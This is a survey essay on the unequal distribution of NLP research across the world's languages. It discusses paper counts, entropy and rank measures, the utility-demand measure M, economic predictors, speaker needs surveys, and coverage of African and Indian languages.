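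Each language's share of papers can differ in specialised fields. In *Natural Language Processing in the Legal Domain*, a survey that now runs to 2024, Hartung, Katz and colleagues (2023) labelled 932 papers by the language of the legal texts they analysed. English had 54 percent and Chinese 10 percent, while German, French, Portuguese, Japanese and Italian had between 3 and 5 percent each. English had a majority even though every country needs tools for its own laws, which gives legal research a reason to use local languages that most NLP research lacks.

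| Count | Papers | Method | Result for English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad | 44,896 from the Anthology, to 2019 | Names in titles | In 3% of titles |
| Ruder and colleagues | 461 talks at ACL 2021 | Labels by hand | Only language in 69% |
| Gagnier and Kirubakaran | 431 from the Anthology, to 2022 | Labels by hand | Studied in 47% |
| Barkhordar and colleagues | 7,906 from recent conferences, 2023–2025 | Language model | Only language in 78% |
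| Hartung and colleagues | 932 on law, 2013–2024 | Labels by hand | Studied in 54% |

In the two counts from the selective conferences, English is the only language in roughly 70 to 80 percent of papers. These counts are the best estimate for the most prestigious part of the field, but they do not apply to the Anthology as a whole.

### Entropy

The share of English describes one language. To describe the whole distribution with a single number, Joshi and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. For one conference in one year, they counted the papers that mention each language. They then divided each count by the sum of all the counts, which gives every language a share p, and the shares add up to 1. The entropy is

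S = −Σ p × ln(p)

where Σ means adding up the results for all languages and ln is the natural logarithm. If every paper mentions the same single language, the entropy is 0. It rises as the mentions spread over more languages and as their shares become more equal.

If a conference has three languages with shares of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the natural logarithms of the shares are −0.105, −2.996 and −2.996, so the entropy is 0.90 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 2.996 + 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.39. With shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three languages. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common languages that would be just as diverse, which is about 1.5 for the first conference and almost 3 for the second.

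Joshi and colleagues found the most even spread of papers across languages at LREC and the workshops. They also found that entropy rose markedly at ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and LREC in the 2010s, which they thought might be due to growing interest in transfer methods.

Such methods can raise the entropy without much research on any new language. Suppose that the first conference above has 100 papers, each mentioning one language: 90 English, 5 Chinese and 5 German. Adding one paper that tests a multilingual model on 100 other languages doubles the number of mentions to 200, and the share of English falls from 0.90 to 0.45. The entropy rises from 0.39 to 3.19, as if the conference had 24 equally common languages, although 90 of its 101 papers are still about English. Counting each paper once and dividing it among its languages would avoid most of this increase.

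Entropy also ignores which languages are involved. If every paper on German dealt with Hausa instead, the number would stay the same.

### Ranks by resource class

Joshi and colleagues ranked all languages at each conference by the number of papers that mention them. They then grouped the ranks by their six resource classes, from class 0 (almost no data) to class 5 (the most). For each class, they averaged 1/rank over the languages and divided 1 by that average. The result is the inverse of the mean reciprocal rank, and a low value means that the class is prominent at the conference.

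If a class has three languages, ranked 1st, 2nd and 10th, the average of the reciprocals of their ranks (1, 0.5 and 0.1) is 0.53, and the inverse of that average is 1.9. The ordinary average of the ranks would be 4.3. The measure therefore depends mostly on the best-ranked languages in a class and less on the unstudied ones, even if there are many of them.

| Class | ACL | EMNLP | LREC | Workshops |
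|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 | 63 | 67 | 45 | 59 |
| 2 | 157 | 172 | 104 | 133 |
| 1 | 372 | 367 | 261 | 293 |
| 0 | 725 | 698 | 811 | 667 |

The seven languages of class 5 would get the best and lowest possible score, 2.7, if they held the first seven places, so their score of 3 at ACL is almost the best possible. Their score of 2 at LREC is below that minimum, probably because 2.7 was rounded down. At ACL, class 2 scored 157 and class 0 scored 725.

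LREC and the workshops gave more room than ACL to languages in classes 1 to 4. Joshi and colleagues call these two venues the most inclusive for every class, but in their table LREC did worse than ACL for class 0, scoring 811 against 725 (lower is better). This may be an accident of the method, because class 0 has very few mentions and one false match for an obscure language name can improve the score considerably.

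Class 0 has 2,191 of the 2,485 languages, so they cannot all rank near the top. If the languages were ranked in random order, each class would tend to score about 296. At ACL, classes 2 to 5 do better than that, class 1 does somewhat worse and class 0 does much worse. Class 2, with a score of 157, is far behind English and German, but its languages still get more attention than a language picked at random.

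### Research outside the Anthology

All of these counts except the one for law use the Anthology, or conferences within it, to represent the field, which is still normal practice. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) uses an Anthology snapshot from May 2026 to count the benchmarks for each language, and acknowledges that this leaves out work from other venues.

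Ranathunga and de Silva tested the assumption for three languages with millions of speakers: Sinhala in Sri Lanka, Sindhi in Pakistan and India, and Hausa in West Africa. For each language, they took a published survey of NLP research and checked where the papers it cited had appeared. Very few were in the Anthology, even in LREC or the workshops. Most of the Sinhala papers came from regional conferences of the IEEE, an engineering association, and much of the Sindhi work was in regional journals.

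They also searched Google Scholar, which covers a far wider range of publications, for each language's name together with "natural language processing". They ran the same search for Gujarati and Gorontalo.

| Language | Anthology papers that mention it | Google Scholar results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 189 | 1,960 | 10 |
| Sinhala | 100 | 1,130 | 11 |
| Hausa | 94 | 779 | 8 |
| Sindhi | 35 | 653 | 19 |
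| Gorontalo | 0 | 81 | – |

Hausa looks almost three times as well studied as Sindhi in the Anthology, but in Google Scholar the difference is about a fifth. Comparisons between two languages with a few dozen Anthology papers each are therefore unreliable.

However, the Scholar figures overstate the amount of research. Hausa had more results for "part of speech" (960) than for "natural language processing" (779), probably because linguists who do no computing also use the first term. The current version of *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (2024) reports that a search of four databases in July 2026 returned 17,618 results, which screening reduced to 36 core papers. Google Scholar had all 36, while Scopus, a curated database that many universities use, had only 10.

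Ranathunga and de Silva also report no Scholar figures for Dutch or German. Researchers publish on those languages outside the Anthology too, so a ratio of ten for Sinhala does not mean its share of all research is ten times larger than it seems.

Researchers in Sri Lanka suggest several reasons why authors publish elsewhere. Many universities in the Global South give credit only for publications in indexed venues, but most workshops that welcome papers on low-resource languages are not indexed. Travel to the main conferences is expensive, and visas can be hard to get. They also say that many reviewers are sceptical of a method tested only on a little-known language, and that authors eventually stop submitting.

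There is some evidence that some reviewers judge papers by their language rather than their merits. Barkhordar and colleagues used a language model to look for such comments in reviews. It found them in 14.8 percent of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, and in 0.4 percent of reviews of papers on English. Most of these comments were negative. In a hand-labelled sample, the most common complaint was that the authors had not shown that their method worked in other languages, although they had never claimed that it did.

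The definitions partly explain the size of that gap. The model could flag a request for more languages only if the paper had limited itself to certain languages. Papers on English often do not limit themselves this way, and asking for more languages is then a fair request. The reviews also came mostly from accepted papers, so the figures may miss some of the harshest comments.

National conferences also publish many papers. Blasi and colleagues note that the Japanese NLP society's conference published 396 papers in 2020. Two conferences of that size would have more papers than the Anthology had with "Japanese" in the title up to 2019, although some of the conference papers will be about other languages.

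The Anthology does include some papers written in languages other than English. It covers the French national conference, TALN, where Ducel and her colleagues published *Langues par défaut?* (Ducel, Fort and colleagues, 2022), a French companion to their study. But Gagnier and Kirubakaran cite a figure of only 3,000 papers not in English among the 88,000 it held in 2023. A search can also miss these papers. The French word for German is "allemand", which is neither the English name nor the German one, so the search by Blasi and colleagues would find German in a French paper only if the paper also included the English name, for instance in an abstract.

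Applied research in other disciplines seems to be less concentrated on English. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviews 421 studies that used NLP to analyse students' comments on their teachers. Among the 195 studies whose language the reviewers could determine, 45.6 percent used English, 22.1 percent Chinese and nearly a third other languages, even though all the search terms were in English. However, many of the other 226 studies may well have used English too.

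Including all this work would probably lower English's share considerably. Much of the gain would go to languages such as Japanese, Chinese and French, which have national societies or large research communities and already rank near the top. Sinhala and Sindhi would also gain, and might overtake some European languages that have little research of their own. For many smaller languages, there may be little to add. A search well beyond the Anthology found only 36 papers across all of Ghana's languages.

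Research outside the Anthology can also be hard to build on. Of the Sinhala papers Ranathunga and de Silva examined, 11 percent had released a dataset, 10 percent their code and 6 percent a working tool. Two groups separately started a Sinhala WordNet, a database of word meanings and the relations between them, within a few years of each other. Neither group finished, and neither version is available.

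## When low attention amounts to neglect

Ranathunga and de Silva found no ACL Anthology paper that mentioned Gorontalo, despite its million native speakers. Whether this is neglect depends on how much research Gorontalo should get. If every speaker counts equally, it should get much less than Hindi or Bengali, but if every language counts equally, it should get the same amount. If the amount should depend on what Gorontalo speakers want, someone has to ask them.

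### Utility, demand and M

Blasi and colleagues (preprint 2021; ACL 2022) proposed a measure that makes the standard of need explicit. It combines the quality of the technology in each language with the weight the language deserves.

They call the quality "utility" and calculate it for one task at a time:

u = performance ÷ best possible performance

Where nobody knows the best possible performance, the study uses the best result in any language. For translation, it divides each BLEU score by 70, the score reported between Serbian and Croatian, so a system that scores 35 has a utility of 0.5. Few other pairs could come near 70, because Serbian and Croatian are extremely similar. These utilities are therefore better for comparing languages than for judging whether a system is good.

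The weight is called "demand". If a language has n speakers, its demand is

d = n^τ ÷ Σ n^τ

where Σ means adding up over all languages and the exponent τ (tau) lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 1, a language with four times as many speakers has four times the demand, so every speaker counts equally. At τ = 0.5 it has twice the demand. At τ = 0 all languages have the same demand, whether they have 900 million speakers or 900.

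Multiplying the two for each language and adding up the results gives the overall measure:

M = Σ d × u

M is 1 if every language has perfect technology and 0 if none has any that works. Suppose that there are only three languages:

| Language | Speakers | Utility | Demand at τ = 1 | Demand at τ = 0.5 | Demand at τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| B | 90 million | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
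| C | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| **M** | | | **0.86** | **0.75** | **0.50** |

At τ = 1, M is 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.86. The same technology scores only 0.50 at τ = 0, because language C counts as much as language A.

The choice of τ also determines which language should have priority. Perfecting the technology for one language raises M by that language's demand times the utility it still lacks. At τ = 1, the largest gain comes from language A (0.09), even though A already has good technology. At τ = 0.5, the largest gain comes from B (0.11), and at τ = 0, it comes from C (0.30).

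The priorities among real languages change in the same way. At τ = 1, Blasi and colleagues' priorities are very large languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, most of which already have good technology. At intermediate values, the priorities are languages with many speakers and poor technology, including Amharic, Bengali, Yoruba, Urdu and Oromo. Near τ = 0, they are languages of small communities, such as Warlpiri in Australia and Itelmen in Siberia.

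These lists leave out cost. The last small improvement in Mandarin may be far more expensive than the first usable system in Oromo, so a ranking by gain per dollar could differ considerably. M also counts a rise in utility from 0.1 to 0.2 the same as one from 0.8 to 0.9, even if the system is useless at 0.2. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between test scores and real benefit may not be so simple.

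At τ = 0, M mostly reflects how many languages anyone has tested. In 2021, published results for translation from English covered 101 languages, and M was 0.25 at τ = 1 but about 0.005 at τ = 0. The calculation includes some 6,500 languages, so perfect translation for all 101 would have raised M at τ = 0 only to 0.016. *GlobalBench* (2023), which tracks progress with the same measure, had datasets in 190 languages but system results in only 62.

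The choice of τ is a judgement about what matters, so no experiment can determine the right value. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, used τ = 1 to measure the benefit to all speakers. A value of 0 makes more sense for someone who cares about the survival of languages.

Blasi and colleagues also used trade, rather than numbers of speakers, to estimate demand for translation. Azerbaijan bought 16.8 percent of its imports from Russia and 14.7 percent from Turkey, so by this measure demand for translation into Azerbaijani is greater from Russian and Turkish than from English. Their ranking included pairs such as Russian-Armenian and Mongolian-Chinese, which NLP researchers rarely, if ever, study.

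### Speakers, money and papers

Blasi and colleagues also tested whether the number of papers on a language follows its number of speakers or their economic output. To estimate that output, they divided each country's GDP among its languages in proportion to their speakers. Nahuatl, for example, has 1.7 million speakers, about 1.3 percent of Mexico's population, so they assigned it 1.3 percent of Mexico's GDP.

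Most languages have no papers at all, so their statistical models had two parts. One handled the large number of languages with no papers, and the other predicted the number of papers. Each part used GDP, speakers or no predictor, which gave nine models. The score of a model estimates how well it would predict a language it had not seen. It adds up, over all languages, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual number of papers. Five of the nine models show the pattern:

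| Number of papers predicted from | Absence of papers predicted from | Points behind the best model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | GDP | 0 | – |
| GDP | Speakers | 20.2 | 6.3 |
| Speakers | GDP | 31.9 | 9.8 |
| Speakers | Speakers | 69.8 | 13.2 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 437.1 | 46.9 |

GDP predicted the number of papers somewhat better than the number of speakers did. The difference was 69.8 points, more than five times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the number of speakers was also a good predictor. On its own, it scored 367 points better than no predictor, which is 84 percent of the improvement from GDP.

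GDP and speaker numbers are also strongly correlated, partly because of how the researchers calculated GDP. They gave Nahuatl 1.3 percent of Mexico's GDP, which is the same as multiplying its speakers by Mexico's average income. The test therefore compared speaker numbers with speaker numbers multiplied by average income. Its result means that adding income improves the prediction, not that speaker numbers are unimportant. No model used both predictors in the same part, so the test does not measure how much income adds.

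The method also assumes that everyone in Mexico has the same income. If Nahuatl speakers earn less than average, as seems likely, it overstates their GDP. It would understate the GDP of a rich minority. Other researchers have divided GDP differently. Ranathunga and de Silva split each country's GDP among the languages that people there speak natively, and found a moderate correlation (0.56) between a language's GDP and the size of its Wikipedia. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) counts everyone who speaks a language, but only in countries where it is official. The two rules give very different GDPs for a language such as English, which many people in much of Africa use but few speak natively.

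GDP also predicts which countries datasets cover. *Dataset Geography* (2021) examined which countries the people and places mentioned in datasets come from, and found that GDP was the best single predictor. GDP per person was a weaker predictor, which again suggests that a country's size matters as well as its wealth.

Among African languages, speaker numbers seem to matter less. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the number of speakers and the number of papers, and attributed the differences to institutions, data and language policy. Amharic, with 57 million speakers, accounted for 204 of the 1,902 papers. But the comparison covered only the 17 languages with more than 20 papers each. Leaving out the least-studied languages removes much of the variation that speaker numbers might have explained.

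Blasi and colleagues counted studies of translation into and out of English, mostly from annual competitions and recent conferences. Their speaker figures appear to exclude people who also know English, which would explain why they list only 30 million German speakers.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Studies into English | Studies from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 232.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Burmese | 31.4 | 2 | 0 |
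| Malayalam | 30.7 | 0 | 0 |
| German | 30.4 | 25 | 33 |
| Sinhala | 17.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Romanian | 16.8 | 13 | 11 |

German had 58 studies and Bengali 2, although Bengali had more than seven times as many speakers by this count. Sinhala had 2 and Romanian 24, although they have similar numbers of speakers. Malayalam, in southern India, had none. The organisers of the competitions chose many of these languages, so a few people's decisions may account for part of the gap.

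The figures are from 2021, and Bengali has gained attention since. It came much closer to German in Barkhordar and colleagues' count of recent conference papers on all subjects, but its 11 papers are still very few for a language of this size.

Blasi and colleagues also found that the extra work of covering more languages brought researchers no clear reward in citations. They compared each paper's citations with those of other papers from the same year and venue. Adding a general effect of the number of languages did not noticeably improve their predictions (a difference of 0.9, with a standard error of 0.6).

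*Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?* (Søgaard, 2022) cites this study as showing that papers on languages other than English attract fewer citations. The study did not test that, because it counts a paper on Hausa alone the same way as a paper on English alone, as covering one language.

### The case for calling it neglect

The charge of neglect rests on four claims: research favors a few languages, speaker numbers do not explain this, the imbalance leaves people worse off, and more research would help them.

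The skew is well documented, but research on English may not be meant only for English speakers. Many researchers use English to improve methods because the data and earlier results are there. Some of the gains carry over to other languages. Pretraining, for example, now helps any language with enough text. But as Bender pointed out, nobody can tell how well a method works in another language without testing it there. Søgaard compares the hope that English research will eventually benefit everyone with the argument that tax cuts for the rich will eventually help the poor. Either could be true, but the benefit is hard to predict in both cases.

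The number of people who speak a language predicts a good deal about how much research it receives, but it doesn't explain why German had so many more translation studies than Malayalam. Income is one explanation, though it may only be a proxy for universities and data. Researchers work where there are jobs, and they study languages for which they can get text.

There is some evidence for this. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,462 records of new datasets from Anthology papers and identified the countries the data represented, though only 18 percent of the records could be linked explicitly to a country. Countries with more universities had more datasets about them (a correlation of 0.65), and rich countries had far more than others. But large countries tend to have more of everything, including universities, so the correlation may partly reflect size. A 2026 study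 of AI resources by language, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, uses separate figures for speakers, regional income, distance to the nearest university and research spending, which is the kind of data needed to tell these explanations apart.

Even if differences between universities explain the whole gap, Malayalam speakers still have less research on their language than German speakers do. A language can be neglected without anyone ignoring it on purpose. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because if Kerala has too few research posts, urging researchers in Berlin to study Malayalam will achieve little.

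A lack of data is a weaker excuse, because much of the data comes from research. Søgaard argues that using English because English data is plentiful only makes that data more plentiful. Søgaard also points out that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, needed only 40 gigabytes of text, and estimates that at least the 100 biggest languages have that much. The estimate is too optimistic for some languages with many speakers. The Somali text in the HPLT v2 dataset comes to only about 4 gigabytes, assuming seven or eight bytes per word.

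A more radical reply is that money is the right measure of need. Companies often have to measure it that way, since they cannot survive on customers who don't pay. By that standard, research is distributed roughly as it should be, so the charge of neglect depends on rejecting the standard. Rejecting it seems right for publicly funded research, because a poor person needs to understand a medical instruction as much as a rich one does.

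Søgaard considers five common justifications for inequality and reaches a similar conclusion. Applied to NLP, they are that English offers the best opportunities, that early users of a product deserve priority, that laboratories may decide for themselves, that other technologies also start with English, and that some groups have special needs. Søgaard accepts only the last, so the main question becomes what speakers of other languages need.

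### Speakers who also use a larger language

Many speakers of little-studied languages also use a larger one, so a missing tool may do them little harm. The best evidence comes from creoles, languages that grew out of contact between several others. For *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (2022), Lent, Ogueji and colleagues talked to experts on creoles and surveyed 37 speakers. Interest in technology depended largely on how well the community knew the local prestige language, usually English, French or Portuguese.

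In Hawaii, nearly all speakers of Hawaiian Pidgin are also highly proficient in English, and speakers and experts had trouble thinking of reasons for separate technology. Some complained that navigation systems could not handle their accents or mispronounced local street names, but they wanted the English systems to work better for them. In Haiti, only a small part of the population speaks French. People use Haitian Creole for most of daily life, and technology for it was in high demand.

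The survey was small. Lent and colleagues recruited respondents through Twitter and Reddit with questionnaires in English and French, so they missed Haitians who speak only Creole, the people who probably need the technology most. The contrast with Hawaii might well be sharper in a larger sample that included them.

*What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, a survey that collected 811 valid responses in late 2024 from speakers of 70 Indonesian regional languages. Respondents rated how important each technology was for their own language. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (everyone says "not important") to 1 (everyone says "very important").

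| Technology | Importance |
|---|---|
| Search for information | 0.860 |
| Machine translation | 0.771 |
| Grammar checking | 0.696 |
| Text to speech | 0.684 |
| Speech to text | 0.678 |
| Digital assistants | 0.664 |

The questionnaire was in Indonesian, the national language, so respondents could already read a larger language. They still considered tools for their regional language important, and they most often wanted translation from that language into Indonesian. Someone who reads Indonesian comfortably may still find it easier to say something complicated in Javanese.

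Calling a technology important on a form takes little effort, however, and the researchers distributed the form partly through language teachers and local-language ambassadors, who are probably keener than most. Nearly all respondents used computers or phones regularly. The survey is good evidence that many bilingual people want such tools, but weaker evidence of how many would use them.

Low use does not prove low need. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024) points out that people may not use a technology because it does not exist in their language or because they do not want it. Azime and colleagues distributed a questionnaire in several African countries, and most respondents had difficulty finding online material in their own languages. They mentioned Google Translate more than any other tool, but often doubted how well it worked. *Language Resources and Technologies for Non-Scheduled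 and Endangered Indian Languages* (2022) quotes a report that 60 percent of people who use the internet in Indian languages avoid online services because too little is available in their language. Research can solve only part of this problem, since a bank, for example, also has to decide to offer its website in Marathi.

In many countries, the larger language has also received little research. A Nigerian who speaks a small language at home may use Nigerian Pidgin with people from elsewhere, but Tan and Duan found no catalogued datasets for it. Bilingualism can therefore shift some of the need for technology from the smaller language to the larger one.

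### Papers and products

A shortage of papers might do no harm. Companies make most of the products people use, and a company could build an excellent Yoruba translator without publishing anything.

The results of Hakimov and colleagues partly support this objection. They tested nine language models in 30 languages with 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using certain other words or negotiating over a set of items. The seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, tended to do better in languages associated with a larger GDP. The correlation was positive for all seven but statistically significant for only two.

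The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, showed no such pattern. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese and 91.8 in English. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 84.4 in English to 75.6 in Maltese, but still did better in Maltese than any open model. These companies have evidently found ways to serve some languages with a small economy and little text on the web.

However, 24 of the 30 languages are official languages of the European Union, and the other six are Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. Hakimov and colleagues acknowledge that most languages of Africa and of South and Southeast Asia are missing. Malta has a small economy, but its government and EU institutions use Maltese in writing, and most African languages have nothing comparable. The test cannot show whether multilingual models make research on those languages unnecessary.

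Users of smaller languages also paid more. Across all the models, the typical language other than English cost 31 percent more to use and scored 10 percent lower. The extra cost comes largely from tokenizers, which split each Maltese word into about three tokens.

Companies also depend on published research. Søgaard notes that the great majority of public datasets are in English, which makes it easier for new companies to launch products for English speakers. A large company can collect its own data, but it has little commercial reason to do so for a language whose speakers have little money. Hakimov and colleagues draw the same conclusion for the smallest European languages, and argue that public funding matters most for them.

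There is also direct evidence that organised research can help. Blasi and colleagues found that systems for producing the forms of a word, such as "runs" from "run", had steadily improved over several years and by 2021 covered about 140 languages. Much of the progress came from UniMorph, a project in which language experts around the world contributed small, carefully checked datasets and received credit as authors. But few people need a program that only produces word forms. This success may be hard to repeat in translation and speech synthesis, which people do use, because both require much more data and computing power.

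Søgaard suggests forcing the change by limiting English papers, penalising them or banning them for a year at the main conferences. ACL alone accepted 702 papers in 2022, so a ban would redirect a lot of work. Søgaard concedes that some researchers would translate English datasets by machine. A bigger weakness is that researchers could comply by switching to German or Chinese instead of languages that need more research.

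### Small local languages

All of these arguments assume that speakers of different languages need roughly the same technology. Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, disagrees. Bird, a researcher who works with a Kunwinjku-speaking Aboriginal community in northern Australia, divides languages by how people use them:

- Standardised languages have an agreed spelling, schools and mass media. Bird also includes languages that are moving in this direction, such as Irish and Zulu.
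- Local languages are small and mainly spoken, and many are Indigenous or endangered.
- Contact languages connect people from different communities. They include creoles and regional varieties of languages such as English.

The term "low-resource" covers all three. Bird quotes the researcher Kuhn, who finds it ridiculous to use one term for both Tamil and Cree. Tamil has 75 million speakers and a written literature thousands of years old, while Cree, the biggest Indigenous language in Canada, has 75,000 speakers and few written texts.

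Tamil speakers can use the same kinds of tools as English speakers, so it makes sense to measure the gap in quality between Tamil and English tools and try to close it. Bird argues that this approach does not work for a local language. Its speakers usually read, trade and deal with the government in another language, and use their own for family, stories and knowledge of the land. A system that translates government websites into the local language would serve a purpose that the other language already serves.

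Bird's main example is from the COVID-19 pandemic. The authorities told Yolŋu people, who live in the same region, to wash their hands and keep apart. Many lived in overcrowded houses where they could hardly keep apart, and telling them to stay in family groups would have made more sense. The authorities also chose one person to spread the news instead of going through the elders. A better translation system would have solved neither problem. The elders asked for a conversation in which both sides could work out what the advice should be.

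Bird therefore recommends improving technology for contact languages, such as Aboriginal English, and relying on local people to pass messages on in the local languages. Bird had already argued in 2020 that tools for the local languages should come out of work with their speakers. One possibility is a program that finds important words in recordings of elders, so that learners can discuss them. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) adds that technology may suit some contact varieties better than others.

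This is a serious problem for M at low values of τ. When all languages count equally, Warlpiri is one of Blasi and colleagues' priorities, and a perfect Warlpiri translation system would raise M as much as a perfect Bengali one. If Warlpiri speakers don't want the system, that increase represents no gain in utility. Changing τ would not help, because the mistake is measuring utility by translation quality. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot replace a close look at what each group needs.

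But Bird's evidence about what people want is limited. It comes mainly from one part of Australia and from Kuhn's report on Indigenous communities in Canada. Of the communities Kuhn's team had spoken with, only the Inuit showed much interest in translation to and from English or French. Most of the others preferred tools for learning their language. Elsewhere the answers differ. Indonesians ranked translation second, and some people told Lent and colleagues that it could help revive Louisiana Creole by giving learners more to read. It would be careless to assume either that speakers of local languages want translation or that they don't.

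Bird's argument also does not weaken the case for research on larger languages. Bengali, Amharic and Yoruba have millions of speakers who read and write them, and Bird agrees that expanding ordinary language technology is the right aim for such languages. The argument strengthens the case for research on contact languages like Nigerian Pidgin, since technology in these languages can reach speakers of many smaller languages at once.

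Speakers of these languages do not all need the same tools. Haitian Creole speakers mostly welcomed spellcheckers, while Nigerian Pidgin speakers rejected them because they value the freedom to write as they like. Al Kautsar and colleagues contrast their Indonesian results with a survey of 327 German dialect speakers, who cared more about digital assistants than about translation.

The Indonesian survey also suggests that interest changes as a language declines. Speakers of threatened languages rated every technology between 4 and 9 percent higher than respondents as a whole. Speakers of languages close to extinction rated most of them much lower, by 21 percent for translation and 35 percent for grammar checking. The last group had only 17 people, so its exact figures mean little, but an interview with a government official supports the pattern. The remaining speakers of Beilel, five pairs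 of siblings who barely understand it, had declined the government's offers to revive it and mostly used a neighbouring language.

It would be hard to call the lack of a translator for Beilel neglect. That charge is easier to make for Bugis, which has about 4 million speakers. Those who answered the survey strongly supported developing technology for the language, but Al Kautsar and colleagues found less than 10 megabytes of text to train on.

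## Which languages of the Global South are missed

Bugis and Indonesian are both languages of Indonesia, and so of the Global South. Tan and Duan found 196 datasets for Indonesian, but Bugis has received far less research. The phrase "neglect of the Global South" points to roughly the right continents, but it is a poor guide to which languages are neglected.

### Where the term fits

The term "Global South" fits the pattern of neglect best in Africa and much of South Asia. Blasi and colleagues ranked languages by number of papers, and none of the top 22 was from sub-Saharan Africa. Even Bengali, a very large and prestigious language, is badly served. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) reports that it has about 285 million speakers, official status in Bangladesh and more than 1,400 years of literature. Its speakers make up between 3 and 4 percent of the world's population, but less than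 0.5 percent of web content is in Bengali.

Roy and Roy also calculate that English has 67 times as much training text as Bengali. They acknowledge that this figure compares two different collections, so it gives only the rough size of the gap.

China is often considered part of the Global South, but Mandarin is hard to call neglected because Chinese comes second to English in most counts of papers. Hindi is a less clear case. It is among the 22 languages with the most papers, but it has so many speakers that Blasi and colleagues still treat it as a priority when they weight every speaker equally.

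The term "Global South" also leaves out languages that have as little data as any in Africa. Joshi and colleagues put Warlpiri, in Australia, in class 0, and Cherokee, in the United States, in class 1 with Bhojpuri, which has tens of millions of speakers in northern India and Nepal. Because Australia and the United States are rich countries, a programme for the Global South would help neither Warlpiri nor Cherokee.

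These mismatches arise because the term sorts countries, while languages also lose out inside countries. There are three gaps to keep apart:

- Between countries: Sinhala gets far less translation research than Romanian, which has about as many speakers.
- Between official and other languages of one country: Indonesian has far more data than Bugis.
- Between a standard language and its dialects: researchers mostly use the written standard, which can differ greatly from what people speak at home.

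Of the three gaps, only the one between countries has much to do with the divide between the Global North and South. Gaps between languages also exist within Northern countries, such as between French and Breton in France or English and Cherokee in the United States. The same group of speakers can be disadvantaged by all three gaps at once.

### Africa

Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) made the fullest recent count of African NLP research by language and task. For *Charting the Landscape of African NLP*, they labelled 734 papers published between 2019 and November 2024. They searched NLP, speech and machine-learning venues for "Africa", the names of its 54 countries and the names of 53 languages, then added papers that African researchers recommended.

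Alabi and colleagues counted 2,271 African languages and dialects in the papers, but over 70 percent of these appeared in fewer than five papers, and only about 20 percent appeared in ten or more. The total can exceed the 2,144 languages that Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, gives for the whole continent because it also includes dialects, creoles and sign languages. A few huge multilingual datasets, such as Taxi-1500 with 420 African languages, probably account for most of the breadth of coverage.

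The most studied languages are mostly large ones, and 11 of the top 20 are among the most widely spoken in Africa. Alabi and colleagues list 21 datasets built for a particular task that cover just one African language. Six are for Swahili, four for Amharic and three for Yoruba, leaving eight for all other African languages. Swahili is also the only African language in four well-known multilingual tests of question answering, search, mathematics and common sense.

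South Africa is an exception to the rule that languages with more speakers rank higher. Afrikaans (7.3 million speakers), Tswana (6 million), Pedi (5.3 million) and Tsonga (2.5 million), all official languages of South Africa, are in the top 20, although many African languages have more speakers. Marivate notes that researchers had built text collections and basic tools for ten South African languages by 2014, well before the recent growth in African NLP. Official status and an early start seem to have made up for having fewer speakers, though South Africa also has more money for research than most African countries.

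Comparisons between African countries are harder to interpret. Alabi and colleagues counted the papers on languages spoken in each country. Mozambique had 347 and Nigeria 320, while Uganda, Tanzania, Rwanda, Burundi and Benin each had more than 280. These figures total over 2,000, almost three times the number of papers in the survey, because a paper on Swahili counts for every country where people speak it, and a paper on 50 languages can count for most of the continent. Burundi's high figure is therefore weak evidence of research on Kirundi, the language that nearly everyone there speaks.

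### India

India has 121 languages with more than 10,000 speakers. The constitution recognises 22 of these as "scheduled", and almost 97 percent of the population speaks at least one of them. The 2022 study *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* examined the 22 scheduled languages and English, using four tasks from a popular multilingual benchmark: finding names in text, tagging parts of speech, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions.

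| Language | Speakers (millions) | Tasks with test data, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 691.6 | 4 |
| Bengali | 107.4 | 2 |
| Gujarati | 60.3 | 1 |
| Kannada | 58.8 | 0 |
| Odia | 42.6 | 0 |
| Malayalam | 35.6 | 1 |
| Maithili | 14.3 | 0 |
| Santali | 7.7 | 0 |

Thirteen of India's 22 scheduled languages had no test data for any of the four tasks, despite their official recognition. Kannada was one of them, although it has nearly as many speakers as Gujarati and is the official language of the state that contains Bengaluru, the centre of the country's software industry.

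The study measured the inequality between languages with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if a model performs equally well in every language, and it approaches 1 if the model works in only one. The best models had a coefficient of 0.87 or 0.88 on the task of judging sentences. The study cites estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income inequality.

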